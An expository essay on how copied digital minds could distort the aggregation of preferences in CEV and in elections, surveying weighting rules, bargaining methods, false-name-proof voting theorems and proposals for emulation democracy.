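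If c_i is the amount of computing that mind i will receive and c is the amount needed for an ordinary human life, the weight of mind i is c_i / c. Copies that will stay in storage get no weight, so Dr. Evil's archive adds nothing to his total unless he can run it. If Elsa can afford only enough hardware for one emulation, she can run 1,000 copies at a thousandth of normal speed, and their total weight will be 1. With 1,000 times as much hardware, their total weight will be 1,000.

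The reader admitted that this rule favoured people who could afford more computing power, though less than a rule that ignored speed, and hoped that CEV might distribute computing power more equally. But the AI would have to count people before it could do that. A rich emulation could also gain votes without making copies, by running faster. Shulman and Bostrom report Robin Hanson's estimate that running an emulation twice as fast would at first take close to twice as much hardware. For the price of 1,000 ordinary emulations, a single emulation could run at about 1,000 times normal speed and have 1,000 votes.

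Processor cycles are also a poor measure of how much life a mind will have, because an emulation with badly written software needs more of them to think the same thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman propose that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience, which suggests counting the hours a mind would experience instead. That would also let the AI compare emulations with biological people, whose brains have no processor cycles.

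Counting future hours would give the traveller no credit for the fifty years she has already lived, and almost no weight if she could pay for only one more month of computing. Old people would count for less than young ones. The rule is also circular, because once the AI is running, it may decide who gets computing time. A frozen patient has no future hours if the AI leaves her frozen and perhaps centuries if it revives her, so the AI would have to decide her future before it could work out how much weight to give her wishes about it.

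### Counting sets of values

After rejecting unique hours, Blueberry proposed ignoring experience and comparing what people want. Two beings with the same *utility function*, a complete account of what someone wants and how strongly, would count as one, however different their lives had been. Copying himself would give Dr. Evil more weight only if he changed the copies' values, and Blueberry argued that they would then no longer all want something evil.

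But Dr. Evil could make each copy prefer a slightly different garden, which would give him a trillion utility functions and a trillion supporters. If the AI treated nearly identical functions as the same, it would be using a similarity discount again, and a billion people with nearly the same faith might count as one.

It is also unclear when two utility functions are the same. Shulman and Bostrom explain that, in the standard theory, multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes none of the choices it leads to. The function shows how strongly somebody wants one thing compared with another, but not whether they want things more strongly than somebody else does. The AI would therefore have to treat two Elsas as the same if their functions differed only in scale. It would also need a policy on the Elsas' selfish wishes, which can be worded identically but require different outcomes.

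The traveller has new opinions, so she would get a full vote. If she had lived the same fifty years without changing her values, she would share one vote with the other 999 copies.

Blueberry also suggested giving less weight to each additional copy's wish for the same goal. The first Dr. Evil's wish to destroy the world would count for 1, the next copy's for 1/10, the next for 1/100, and so on. The total for n copies is (10/9)(1 − 1/10^n), which stays below 10/9. The 1,000 Elsas would have a combined weight of about 1.11 on any goal they shared, as would a trillion Dr. Evils.

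This series would be disastrous if it applied to everyone. The wish of 8 billion people not to become paperclips would weigh 1.11, while one man's wish to turn them into paperclips would weigh 1. If strength of feeling also counted, he would prevail by caring 12% more than they did. The programmers could restrict the series to copies, but they would then need to know who was a copy and who came first, since the first Elsa would have a full vote and the fourth a thousandth. If they divided the total equally among the copies to avoid this, they would have shared weight with a bonus of up to 11% for copying.

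### How easy a mind is to find

Paul Almond, another commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, argued that the weight of a copy should depend on how a computer stores or runs it. He had written a series of articles about what he called the *measure* of a mind, which depends on the length of the shortest program that can examine a physical system, such as a computer's memory, and pick out that mind. The shorter the program, the greater the measure. Almond thought an AI would need some such concept, because otherwise it would find human minds in Microsoft Windows. A complicated enough program can extract almost anything from any large file.

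Almond gave no formula in his comment, but a natural one makes the weight proportional to 1/2^L, where L is the length of the program in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. Specifying one of the trillion minds in Dr. Evil's archive takes about 40 bits, since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. Each copy then has about a trillionth of the weight of a single mind, and the whole archive weighs about as much as one mind. For compressed copies, the formula gives almost the same answer as shared weight, and the AI doesn't need to know who made them.

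It is much less effective against copies that are running. Almond thought that a trillion identical copies on separate computers would count separately, so Elsa's 1,000 copies would have a total weight of about 1,000. A Dr. Evil would fail only if he didn't have enough hardware.

The way a computer stores someone's mind also seems a strange reason to ignore her wishes. Suppose a hospital encrypts the memory of a patient's emulation to protect her privacy. If the program that finds her has to contain a 256-bit key, the formula divides her weight by 2^256, leaving almost nothing. Her thoughts are the same as before and she can't tell that anything has happened, so by the criterion in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* she deserves the same moral weight.

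Another possible consequence, raised by the commenter jimrandomh, is that if simpler minds have greater measure, people might gain influence by turning themselves into simpler minds with similar wishes. They would risk their sanity, because it is hard to verify that a simplified mind still wants the same things, and it gets harder the more they simplify it.

### The rules side by side

The table uses the similarity and experience figures above. The calculation for the similarity discount assumes that the Elsas have no similarity to strangers, and the one for unique experience assumes that no copy can weigh more than 1.

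| Rule | 1,000 Elsas on the first day | The traveller after fifty years | How to gain weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head count | 1,000 | 1 | Make copies |
| Shared weight | 1 | 0.001 | Design new minds |
| Similarity discount | 1.01 | 0.003 | Vary traits that don't affect the cause |
| Corrected similarity discount | 1.01 | 0.77 | Vary traits that don't affect the cause |
| Unique experience | 1.003 | 1 | Give copies separate lives |
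| Computing time | 1,000, with hardware for all | 1, with an ordinary lifetime of computing ahead | Buy hardware |
| One weight per set of values | 1 | 1 | Change minor values |
| Shrinking series | 1.11 on shared goals | 1 on goals she no longer shares | Give copies slightly different goals |
| Almond's measure | About 1,000 | About 1 | Run copies on separate computers |

The programmers could avoid choosing a rule themselves. JGWeissman, a commenter, proposed that the AI first extrapolate a small group of moral philosophers and ask them how to weigh everyone else. He expected them to count the trillion Dr. Evils as one person. Another commenter, kodos96, asked who would choose the philosophers and joked about adding a third group to do it. He argued that if the programmers could identify the right people, they could let those people choose the AI's goals directly. JGWeissman replied that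 the philosophers would only have to care about weighing people fairly, and that finding such a group was far easier than specifying what a superintelligence should want.

The commenter torekp thought the AI could ask everyone what was fair. He or she expected the Dr. Evils to answer honestly that they didn't care about fairness, and so to have no say in the rule. Vladimir Nesov disagreed, because a truly evil person might sincerely believe it was fair for Dr. Evil to rule the universe. The trillion copies could also outvote everyone else on how to count copies.

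### The price of a vote

Even ideal philosophers would find it hard to satisfy two demands together. The first is that a new copy should add no weight, so Elsa and a fresh duplicate share one vote. The second is that a copy who has fully diverged should have a full vote. Meeting both means the pair's total rises from 1 to 2 as they diverge, so anyone who makes a copy and lets it diverge gains a vote.

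No formula can remove this conflict, because it comes from the two demands. Shared weight stops people from gaining votes by copying themselves only because the traveller never gets her full vote, and the head count gives her one by letting every new copy add a vote immediately. A rule that meets both demands lets people gain influence by making their copies diverge, and its details only determine how much divergence each vote requires. A small edit to a file is enough under one weight per set of values, while unique experience requires 34 years of separate life for each vote.

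The time that copies need to diverge may not deter Elsa, because they could all live at the same time, and perhaps very quickly. For 1% of the total weight, she would need about 80 million fully diverged copies, each living for about 34 years, or some 2.7 billion years between them. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, given enough hardware. At 1,000 times human speed, 34 years take less than two weeks. The real obstacle is the cost of the computing, and Shulman and Bostrom note that hardware has become enormously cheaper over time.

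Elsa gains votes by copying herself only if the copies tend to share her opinion. As with children, each copy adds 2q − 1 votes to her side on average, where q is the chance that it keeps her opinion instead of opposing it. The programmers might therefore withhold weight from a copy until they could no longer predict its opinions from Elsa's. But Elsa may care about only one question, and a copy could come to disagree with her about music, politics and where to live while still being certain to support her religion. If the programmers required unpredictability on every question, they would have no good reason to give a vote to the children of a strict sect, most of whom also keep their parents' faith.

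That comparison suggests a more modest aim: making it no easier to gain votes by copying than by having children. People already accept that parents can gain influence by raising a family, partly because it is slow and doesn't always work. To keep the two equally difficult, the programmers would have to raise the number of years a copy needed to get a vote as computing became cheaper or copies became more loyal. The traveller would have to meet the same requirement, although she never wanted to gain anyone a vote. If computing became 100 times cheaper, she would have to wait 3,400 years instead of 34 to keep the cost in money the same.

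## How the method of combining preferences changes what copies gain

One way to reduce what people gain by copying themselves is to give each copy less weight. The programmers could instead give every copy a full weight of one and change how the AI combines people's preferences. Depending on the method, one extra individual can decide the whole outcome or a trillion can make no difference.

Suppose the AI has one unit of resources to divide between two causes. A wants as much as possible to go to forests, and B wants the same for cathedrals. Both wishes are impersonal. There is one B, but there are n running copies of A, counting the original, and they all still agree. If forests get a fraction a of the resources, cathedrals get 1 − a.

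### Dividing one unit between two causes

The simplest method is to add up everyone's satisfaction and choose the division with the largest total. If each individual's satisfaction equals the fraction that goes to their cause, the total is na + (1 − a), which equals 1 + (n − 1)a. When n is 1, every division gives a total of 1, so the AI has no reason to prefer any of them. When n is 2 or more, the total is largest if forests get everything, so A's first duplicate is enough to secure the whole unit for forests and later duplicates make no difference.

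This assumes that the last tenth of the resources is worth as much to a cause as the first. If satisfaction grows with the square root of resources instead, the AI maximises n√a + √(1 − a), and forests get n²/(n² + 1). Two As would get 80% for forests, and nine would get 98.8%.

In the comments on the LessWrong post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), Qiaochu_Yuan pointed to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports adding utilities. Suppose the AI and all the individuals rank gambles by expected utility, and the AI is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If two copies have the same utility function u, their part of the sum is (w₁ + w₂)u, and the theorem holds whether w₁ + w₂ is 2 or 1.

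*Nash bargaining* multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. Each person's gain is what they get minus what they would have had without an agreement. If both causes would otherwise get nothing, the AI maximises aⁿ(1 − a). The logarithm of this is n log a + log(1 − a), which is highest when n/a = 1/(1 − a), so forests get n/(n + 1). B always gets something, because the product is zero if cathedrals get nothing. Nash bargaining also doesn't require comparing how strongly different people want things, since multiplying B's utility by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the best division unchanged.

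A *random dictator* method draws one individual by lot and does what that individual wants. Each of the n As would give everything to forests, so forests get everything with probability n/(n + 1). On average, forests get the same amount as under Nash bargaining, but B risks getting nothing.

Two other methods make A's copies useless. The AI could choose the division that is best for the least satisfied individual, which is half each for any n. Or it could require *unanimity* and leave the resources unused unless everyone wants the same division.

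| Method | 1 A | 2 As | 9 As | 99 As |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, satisfaction equals resources | Any division | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding, satisfaction grows with the square root | 50% | 80% | 98.8% | 99.99% |
| Nash bargaining | 50% | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| Random dictator | 50% chance | 67% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
| Best for the least satisfied | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Unanimity | Unused | Unused | Unused | Unused |

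The last two methods are just as unresponsive when the As are 8 billion unrelated people. Under one, B gets half of everything to build cathedrals that nobody else wants. Under the other, one person who wants the AI to do nothing can stop it from curing a disease.

The table would look different if each A wanted resources for herself. If each individual's satisfaction equalled her share of the resources, total satisfaction would be the same for every division, so adding satisfaction would not guarantee the copies any gain. Nash bargaining would give each individual 1/(n + 1). The As would still have n/(n + 1) between them, but making one copy would reduce the original's own share from a half to a third.

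If Dr. Evil's trillion copies face 8 billion people who share a cause of their own, the simplest way of adding preferences leaves those people nothing, while Nash bargaining leaves them 0.8%. That may be plenty if Dr. Evil is merely greedy. If he is cruel, what would happen without an agreement matters much more, because it determines how bad an offer they would accept.

### Blocking and steering

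The rule Yudkowsky sketched for CEV is closer to a pair of thresholds than to any of these methods, because it requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He gave no numbers, but suppose that 10% of the total weight can block a proposal and 90% is needed to steer the future towards one.

To reach a fraction t of the total weight when there are P other people, a copier needs tP/(1 − t) copies. With 8 billion others, blocking an outcome (t = 0.1) takes 0.89 billion copies, and steering the outcome (t = 0.9) takes 72 billion. Someone who wants the Moon left as it is therefore needs 1/81 as many copies as someone who wants a city there.

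Steering takes much more hardware than blocking but only a little more time. An emulation that doubled every month would have enough copies to block after 30 months and enough to steer after 37. A copier needs fewer copies if some people already agree. If 9% of the 8 billion people object to the city, 89 million copies would bring the objectors to 10%.

Yudkowsky's rules offer some protection against a bloc with 10% getting its own way by blocking everything else, because a veto needs more consensus the more it rules out. Excluding all futures but one takes much more agreement than excluding one narrow set. The AI would have to apply this rule to a bloc's vetoes taken together. If it judged each veto separately, the bloc could rule out cities, mines, telescopes and gardens on the Moon one at a time and control the Moon without reaching 90%.

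Even with this protection, the bloc could keep things as they were, which would favour people who were content with the world before the AI started. Yudkowsky had good reasons for accepting such a bias. In his example, humanity's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive now can understand. He thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A low blocking threshold makes it easier for the AI to prevent such losses, but it also means that a person needs fewer copies to get a veto.

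### Bargaining against a lottery

Arbital suggests a different way to handle disagreement, borrowed from Nick Bostrom. In a 2009 blog post, Bostrom imagined that someone unsure which moral theory is true could let delegates for each theory bargain in a parliament. For CEV, the delegates would represent people. They bargain as if the AI would settle the final vote by lot, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the AI doesn't actually do so. A majority of 51% could otherwise ignore everyone else, but this pretence gives even a small minority something to offer, because other delegates want its votes.

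Cederborg points out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the pretence gives enormous power to people who sincerely want to hurt others. He imagines a tiny number of fanatics who believe everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the other delegates offer something the fanatics like better than a small chance of it. The other delegates treat that small chance as real, so to remove it they will agree to a lesser punishment that is certain to happen. The lesser punishment can still be horrific if the AI can think of something far worse.

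A reader of Cederborg's post suggested a smaller case with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. Suppose cake is worth 1 to each of the four ordinary people and a spanking is worth −4. If a lottery picks who decides, its expected value to each of them is 4/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 4, or 0, so they would give up all their cake to avoid it. If the sadist makes one copy of himself, the expected value falls to 4/6 × 1 − 2/6 × 4, or −0.67, and they would accept a guaranteed spanking a sixth as bad to avoid the lottery.

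Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note added to the Arbital article. In his example, 1% of people would like to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. For everyone else, the lottery is then slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1% can "steal the entire future". He wrote that this was more than enough reason not to use random dictatorship as the starting point for bargaining.

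The objection doesn't depend on copying, but copying greatly reduces the number of fanatics it requires. In Yudkowsky's example, about 80 million people would have to want to create Hell, but with copying only one would. If Hell is H times as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery is worthless to P ordinary people once the number of fanatics, including copies, reaches P/H.

| How many times as bad Hell is as Heaven is good | Fanatics needed against 8 billion people |
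|---|---|
| 100 | 80 million |
| 1 million | 8,000 |
| 27 million | About 300 |
| 8 billion | 1 |

In the third row, a cruel Dr. Evil might need only the few hundred uploads that fit on his disks without compression. In the last row he doesn't need copies, but they would still help him, because each one makes the lottery worse and so increases the punishment that other people would accept to avoid it. With the figures in the first row, 160 million fanatics would make the lottery worth −0.98 to everyone else, so they would accept a future almost as bad as Heaven is good.

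Cederborg proposes changing the parliament so that the AI ignores any preference about a particular person unless the preference amounts to concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI taking it into account. Making more copies doesn't get around this rule, since the AI would ignore even a trillion wishes to torture a woman unless she approved of it counting them. The rule doesn't cover preferences about forests or cathedrals, which aren't about anyone in particular. The programmers would also have to decide whether a wish to fill the universe with cathedrals is about the people it would leave with nowhere to live.

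### Voters with false names

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem in online voting, where one person can register many email addresses. Under a *false-name-proof* rule, nobody can benefit from voting more than once. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) shows how majority rule fails to be false-name-proof. If one voter prefers A and two prefer B, the first voter can win by creating two more identities.

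They also describe a rule for two options that passes. If everyone votes for the same option, it wins, and otherwise a fair coin decides. A voter who prefers A has a reason to vote once, because if everyone else votes for B, one vote for A turns a certain win for B into a coin toss, but a second vote changes nothing. However, if 100 people vote for A and one votes for B, A has only a 50% chance of winning.

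Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proved that the choice is hardly better with more options. He considers rules that take in each voter's ranking of the options and give each option a probability of winning. The rule may not take account of who cast which vote. It must be *neutral*, which means that it treats all the options alike, and it must satisfy *participation*, which means that nobody ever benefits from staying at home. It must also be false-name-proof, even against someone who casts additional votes with different rankings. His theorem is that the rules meeting all these requirements are exactly those of the following form:

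1. With some fixed probability k, which may be anything from 0 to 1, the rule picks one of the options uniformly at random.
2. Otherwise, it draws two of the options uniformly at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote ranks the same one of the two higher, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides between them.

Even complete agreement has little effect when there are many options. Suppose there are m options, everyone has the same favourite, and k is 0, which makes the votes matter as much as possible. The favourite wins only if it is one of the two options drawn, which has probability 2/m. With three options it wins two times out of three, and with 100 options it wins 2% of the time. A superintelligence choosing among millions of possible futures this way would almost certainly not choose everyone's favourite.

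Conitzer allows the false names to vote differently from their owner. A fresh copy would normally vote the same way as its original, so a weaker requirement might seem enough. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) requires only that nobody benefits from repeating their own ballot. It considers rules that always pick a definite winner and voters who are never indifferent between two options.

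Their first lemma has a short proof. Suppose a voter adds a second ballot identical to the first. By false-name-proofness, the outcome without the second ballot is at least as good for that voter as the outcome with it. By participation, the outcome with the second ballot is at least as good for whoever cast it as the outcome without it. Both ballots express the same ranking, so each outcome is at least as good as the other by that ranking. Since the ranking has no ties, the outcomes are the same.

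A repeated ballot therefore never changes the result, whoever casts it. Repeated ballots can be removed one at a time until one of each kind is left, so 8 billion people who want a forest and one who wants a meadow get the same result as one of each. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that, if voters may have any ranking, no rule of this kind can be neutral between the options. With one voter on each side of a two-way choice, a rule that ignores who the voters are can pick a winner only by favouring one of the options in advance.

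A rule can do somewhat better if it decides on several projects separately and each voter's opinion of one project doesn't depend on the other projects. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report a theorem by Fioravanti and Massó (2024) for this case. If every combination of projects is a possible outcome, and nobody benefits from lying about what they want or from repeating a ballot, then a project needs either one vote or everybody's to be approved. The thresholds of 10% and 90% lie between those extremes, as would any others the programmers might consider reasonable.

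### When extra votes cost something

These results assume that extra votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) instead assumes that a voter's first vote is free and each additional one costs c. Every voter values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Under these assumptions, a rule is false-name-proof if casting extra votes never gains a voter more than it costs.

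For two options, let x be the number of votes for the leading option and y the number for the other. Under Wagman and Conitzer's rule, the leading option wins for certain if y is 0 and x isn't. In all other cases its chance of winning is

min{1, ½ + c(x − y)}

If the options are treated alike, each must have a one-half chance of winning a tie. Each extra vote may then raise an option's chance by at most c, or somebody would find that vote worth buying. If c is 0.15, an option with three votes against two wins 65% of the time, and one with five against two wins 95% of the time. An option that leads by at least 1/(2c) votes is certain to win.

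Their first theorem is that this is the only *strongly optimal* rule among two-option rules that are neutral, false-name-proof and satisfy participation, meaning that no other such rule gives the leading option a better chance, whatever the votes. In the second theorem, each voter independently prefers the first option with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. As the number of voters goes to infinity, the probability that the rule chooses the option most of them prefer converges to 1. The rule tosses a weighted coin only when the result is close, and close results become rare in large populations.

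This looks promising for CEV, which has billions of voters. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 and winning is worth $1 billion to the person who pays for the copy. Then c is one millionth, and a lead of 500,000 votes guarantees victory. A 51 to 49 split in a population of 8 billion gives a lead of 160 million.

But Wagman and Conitzer point out that c can't be higher than anyone's cost, so it depends on the most determined person in the world. A dispute over the whole future is likely to attract very determined people. If somebody cares a million times more about winning, c falls to a trillionth, and the lead of 160 million gives the majority a 50.016% chance.

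People who want the same outcome can also share the cost. In the example with c at 0.15, suppose two voters prefer each option. If the two who prefer A each buy an extra vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each of them pays 0.15 and gains 0.3. To prevent this, an extra vote must be worth less when more people could share its cost. Wagman and Conitzer's third theorem gives the strongly optimal rule that is safe against such groups. When both options have votes, the leading option's chance is

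min{1, ½ + c/y + c/(y + 1) + … + c/(x − 1)}

In a tie the fractions disappear, and the chance is one half.

This rule doesn't approach majority rule as the population grows. Under the fourth theorem, for any w between 0 and ½, if p lies between 2c/(4c − 2w + 1) and 1 minus that number, then in the limit the rule fails to choose the majority's option with probability at least w. For c = 0.1 and p anywhere from one third to two thirds, it fails at least 40% of the time. In large populations, the sum of the fractions is close to c times the natural logarithm of x/y, so an option's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the votes rather than the lead. At c = 0.1, an option with twice as many votes as its rival has about a 57% chance and would need roughly 148 times as many to be sure of winning.

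Copies made to support a shared cause are well suited to this kind of manipulation. If a copy cost $1,000, a church with a billion members could pay for a million copies of its most reliable believer by collecting $1 from each member. A rule that protected CEV only against buyers acting alone would leave it open to any large organisation.

### A false name has no interests

When a false-name-proof rule disregards 99 invented voters, it affects only the person who invented them, because the invented voters have no interests of their own. But if the rule disregards 99 copies, it may be ignoring the interests of 99 individuals.

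Suppose an operator wants to delete the 1,000 Elsas, who all want to live, and the question goes to a vote. Conitzer and Yokoo's rule for two options would decide it by a coin flip. This would be reasonable if the Elsas were one woman with 1,000 email addresses, but appalling if they were 1,000 women. The rule resists false names because it gives both cases the same treatment.

False names also always vote as their owner wishes, so in the economists' models one person gets the benefit of all the extra votes. Elsa can't rely on this after her copies have lived apart for fifty years, because some of them may no longer care about her interests and may vote against her.

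The cost of an extra vote may also be different. A false name takes some effort to create and earns nothing, whereas a working emulation can earn more than its hardware costs. A business that copies a good engineer for her work can therefore make a profit while also creating an extra supporter for her opinions. In Wagman and Conitzer's terms, c would then be negative, which their theorems don't cover. Taxing copies for their votes would make the cost positive again, but the engineer's copies might reasonably object to paying for a right that other people have for free.

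The comparison is closest when the copies are fresh and the question is impersonal, because a duplicate's vote then adds no new opinion. But the AI would have to recognise that the vote came from a duplicate of Elsa and not from a stranger who agreed with her. If it must treat the two alike, it can't disregard copies without also disregarding ordinary people.

### Four conditions that conflict

This difficulty doesn't depend on the details of any one method. Consider a choice between two options, and suppose the programmers want a rule that meets four conditions:

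1. **Equal treatment.** The result depends only on how many individuals prefer each option, and not on who they are or how they came to exist.
2. **Each copy is one individual.** Making a copy adds one individual to the count, on the side that the copy prefers.
3. **Large majorities prevail.** Among people nobody has copied, there is some fraction t, less than 100%, such that any side with more than t of the people gets more than half of what is at stake. That may be resources or a chance of winning.
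4. **Copy-proofness.** Nobody can get more for their side by making copies of themselves.

No rule can meet all four conditions. Suppose one person wants a meadow and M others want a forest, with M large enough that M/(M + 1) is greater than t. By the third condition, the forest side gets more than half, so the meadow side gets less than half.

The person who wants a meadow now makes copies until there are N of them, all still wanting a meadow, where N is large enough that N/(N + M) is greater than t. The second condition makes the count N for the meadow and M for the forest. The first requires the same result as if the N individuals were unrelated people and no one had been copied. The third gives those people more than half. The copier's side has gone from less than half to more than half, which breaks the fourth condition.

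When t is 90%, ten people who want a forest outnumber one who wants a meadow by enough to get more than half. The meadow side needs 91 copies to reverse the result. Raising t increases the number of copies needed but doesn't solve the problem. The copier needs more than t/(1 − t) copies for each opponent, which is 9 when t is 90%, 99 at 99%, and 999 at 99.9%.

Any three of the conditions are compatible, so every method has to give up at least one.

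| Method, with equal weights unless stated | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Adding utilities | Copy-proofness |
| Nash bargaining | Copy-proofness |
| Random dictator | Copy-proofness |
| Thresholds of 10% to block and 90% to steer | Copy-proofness |
| Wagman and Conitzer's rules | Copy-proofness, although copying costs at least as much as it gains |
| Best for the least satisfied | Large majorities prevail |
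| Unanimity | Large majorities prevail |
| Conitzer's rules | Large majorities prevail |
| Leaving copies out of the base | Each copy is one individual |
| Counting all of a person's copies as one individual | Each copy is one individual |
| Copies share one person's weight | Equal treatment |

Giving one weight to each set of values violates the third condition, because a billion strangers with the same values would together get no more weight than one person.

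The proof uses copies who still agree with their original, but it doesn't depend on why anyone made them. If the programmers want to keep the first three conditions, they have to control how many copies exist when the AI counts people.

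## Elections among people who can copy themselves

If emulations become citizens, governments will have to deal with their numbers long before anyone runs CEV. Most proposals for handling voters who can copy themselves were made with ordinary elections in mind, which are held every few years and decide only who governs until the next one.

### What democracy is supposed to do

The LessWrong discussion of government among emulations began with a question from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong (2013), in *Ideas wanted*, asked whether democracy could survive when one person can become many, and whether it should. He listed nine features that people claim for it:

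1. It gives the government legitimacy.
2. It is fair, because each person has one vote.
3. It aligns the interests of the rulers with those of the ruled.
4. It is stable, because powerful groups can usually take power within the system instead of overthrowing it.
5. It lets ideas about government compete.
6. It often leads to market economies, which create wealth.
7. It often leads to welfare states, which make people happier.
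8. It can do without some kinds of coercion, such as limits on free speech, that other systems need.
9. It stops any one group from holding power indefinitely.

Armstrong thought most of these claims were true only to a weak extent.

Copying would leave some of these features in place. Suppose copies of one man make up 60% of the voters. Each voter still has one vote, and a government run by his party still serves most of the people it rules. But the party no longer has to persuade anybody, and it can stay in power for as long as it can pay for computers. The other 40% have less reason to campaign against the government and more reason to overthrow it. One of Armstrong's readers compared this to one ethnic group outgrowing its neighbours, but 1,000 times faster, and said that people already kill each other over the slower kind of growth.

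Whether the 60% should win depends partly on what voting is for. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo says voting may be a way to find the truth by collecting many different perspectives, or a way to count preferences because preferences are what should decide. On the second view, he says, it would not matter that many minds reasoned in exactly the same way. Their victory might be as worrying as any tyranny of the majority, but it would still be the right result.

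On the first view, it matters a great deal. If three people each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a policy, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If the voters are instead copies who reason identically, the majority is right 60% of the time, no matter how many of them vote.

One of Armstrong's readers proposed a government that would suit the first view. Citizens would each contribute some of their memories to a composite emulation, who would govern in place of an elected leader and would know what it was like to be poor or to lose a child. The builders would merge or remove duplicate memories, so a million fresh copies of one person would contribute no more than that person alone. But a leader who remembers a parent's grief may still not want what the parent wants, and somebody would have to decide which memories were similar enough to merge.

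### A supermajority of digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could vastly outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime, because manufacturers can keep building computers as long as the minds' work pays for the computers. Democratic principles would then entitle the digital minds to political control, including control over welfare payments and property law. Rights that now coexist would conflict. If everyone may reproduce freely, vote equally and draw a basic income, a population that doubles every few months can exhaust the budget and outvote anyone who wants to change the rules.

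They also point out that a company could delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. They are concerned about the minds who die young, but fast replacement would also be a political problem. If 10,000 emulated workers voted for a higher minimum wage, their employer could replace them before the next election with 10,000 who opposed it. A limit on the population would not prevent this, because the number of voters would stay the same.

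David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds might outweigh humans. They define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, but the first route they list to becoming one is fast reproduction, which makes beings more numerous, not more efficient. If a digital mind got exactly as much happiness from $1,000 as a human does, a billion such minds would have more total happiness than a million humans, but a charity with $1,000 to spend would have no reason to prefer them. Mathers allows that the mistake may only be that a subsection is in the wrong place.

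The objection makes little difference to elections, since officials count voters, not how much each one benefits from a dollar. Shulman and Bostrom fear that if the state paid everyone the same basic income, vast numbers of digital minds would drive the payment below what a human needs to survive. Mathers also objects to this, replying that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits that only some citizens can claim, and few people think this unfair, so a state could pay humans more if they cost more to keep alive. Extra votes for humans would be hard to defend this way, because a human doesn't need more votes than an emulation to have the same say.

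Shulman and Bostrom would rather protect humans through a bargain. Digital minds might make the world so rich that humans would do at least 90% as well with 0.01% of its resources as with all of them. But the bargain would be hard to maintain once digital minds had nearly all the votes. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a supermajority of digital minds who want to keep it, which would mean choosing most voters' opinions on the question before those voters existed.

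### Permission to copy

A government could require a licence for every copy. Shulman and Bostrom think human societies would do something similar if people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to support the child, or the state might issue a fixed number of permits. A bond would stop people from making copies they couldn't support, but a billionaire could pay it a million times. A quota would stop even the billionaire, but a government could choose the future voters by giving most of the permits to its supporters.

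People would also make copies without permission. The reader who warned that licensing might leave a large majority of copies without a vote thought the only alternative was to give every copy full rights as soon as it exists. The government would then have to repress illegal copying brutally, because each copy it failed to prevent would be a new citizen. The reader compared the licences to copyright and thought that enforcing them would end all software and hardware outside government control. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), a book about an economy of emulations, also concludes that regulating copying would take strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

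Giving illegal copies the vote and punishing only the person who made them might not resolve the dilemma. Someone devoted to a cause might accept a prison sentence for it, and if his copies won the election, they could pardon him.

Another reader suggested transferring all the maker's rights and property to the illegal copy. This would keep the number of votes the same, but it might not deter anyone because, as a critic replied, an emulation about to become two people has no reason to care more about one than the other. The maker would also become an adult with no rights, an outcome that critics of licensing wanted to avoid. And if he made 100 copies before the police arrived, each might get a hundredth of his property, too little to live on.

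### Votes by running speed

Hanson thinks giving each emulation one vote works badly. Weighting votes by running speed seems feasible to him, although it requires intrusive monitoring. Like weights based on computing time, it would prevent anyone from gaining votes cheaply by running many very slow copies.

Emulations can also change speed, which makes the weights hard to measure. Suppose one rents enough hardware to run at 1,000 times human speed on the day officials measure speeds, and runs at human speed for the other 1,460 days of a four-year term. The officials would give her 1,000 votes. If they used her average speed over the term, she would get about 1.7 votes, but they would have to track every emulation's speed for four years.

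One of Armstrong's readers considered such weights for a different reason. Someone who runs at ten times human speed experiences 40 years under a four-year government, and so might deserve ten times the say in choosing it. When another reader objected that this would favour the rich, the answer was that rich people probably have cheaper ways to buy influence.

Weighting votes by speed would not break up blocs of copies. Hanson calls all the copies of one human a *clan*, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Since wages pay for hardware and hardware determines speed, those clans would probably have most of the votes. He thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics, with high costs from lobbying and repeated changes of policy.

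### A million voters before November

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *New in Draft*, an excerpt from *Strange Intelligence*, imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for the November elections. If the duplicates can't vote, they aren't fully equal to him. Schwitzgebel considers making them wait, but eighteen years seems excessive for minds that are mature from the start. Seven years, which he gives as a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, could still lead to political chaos after a few elections.

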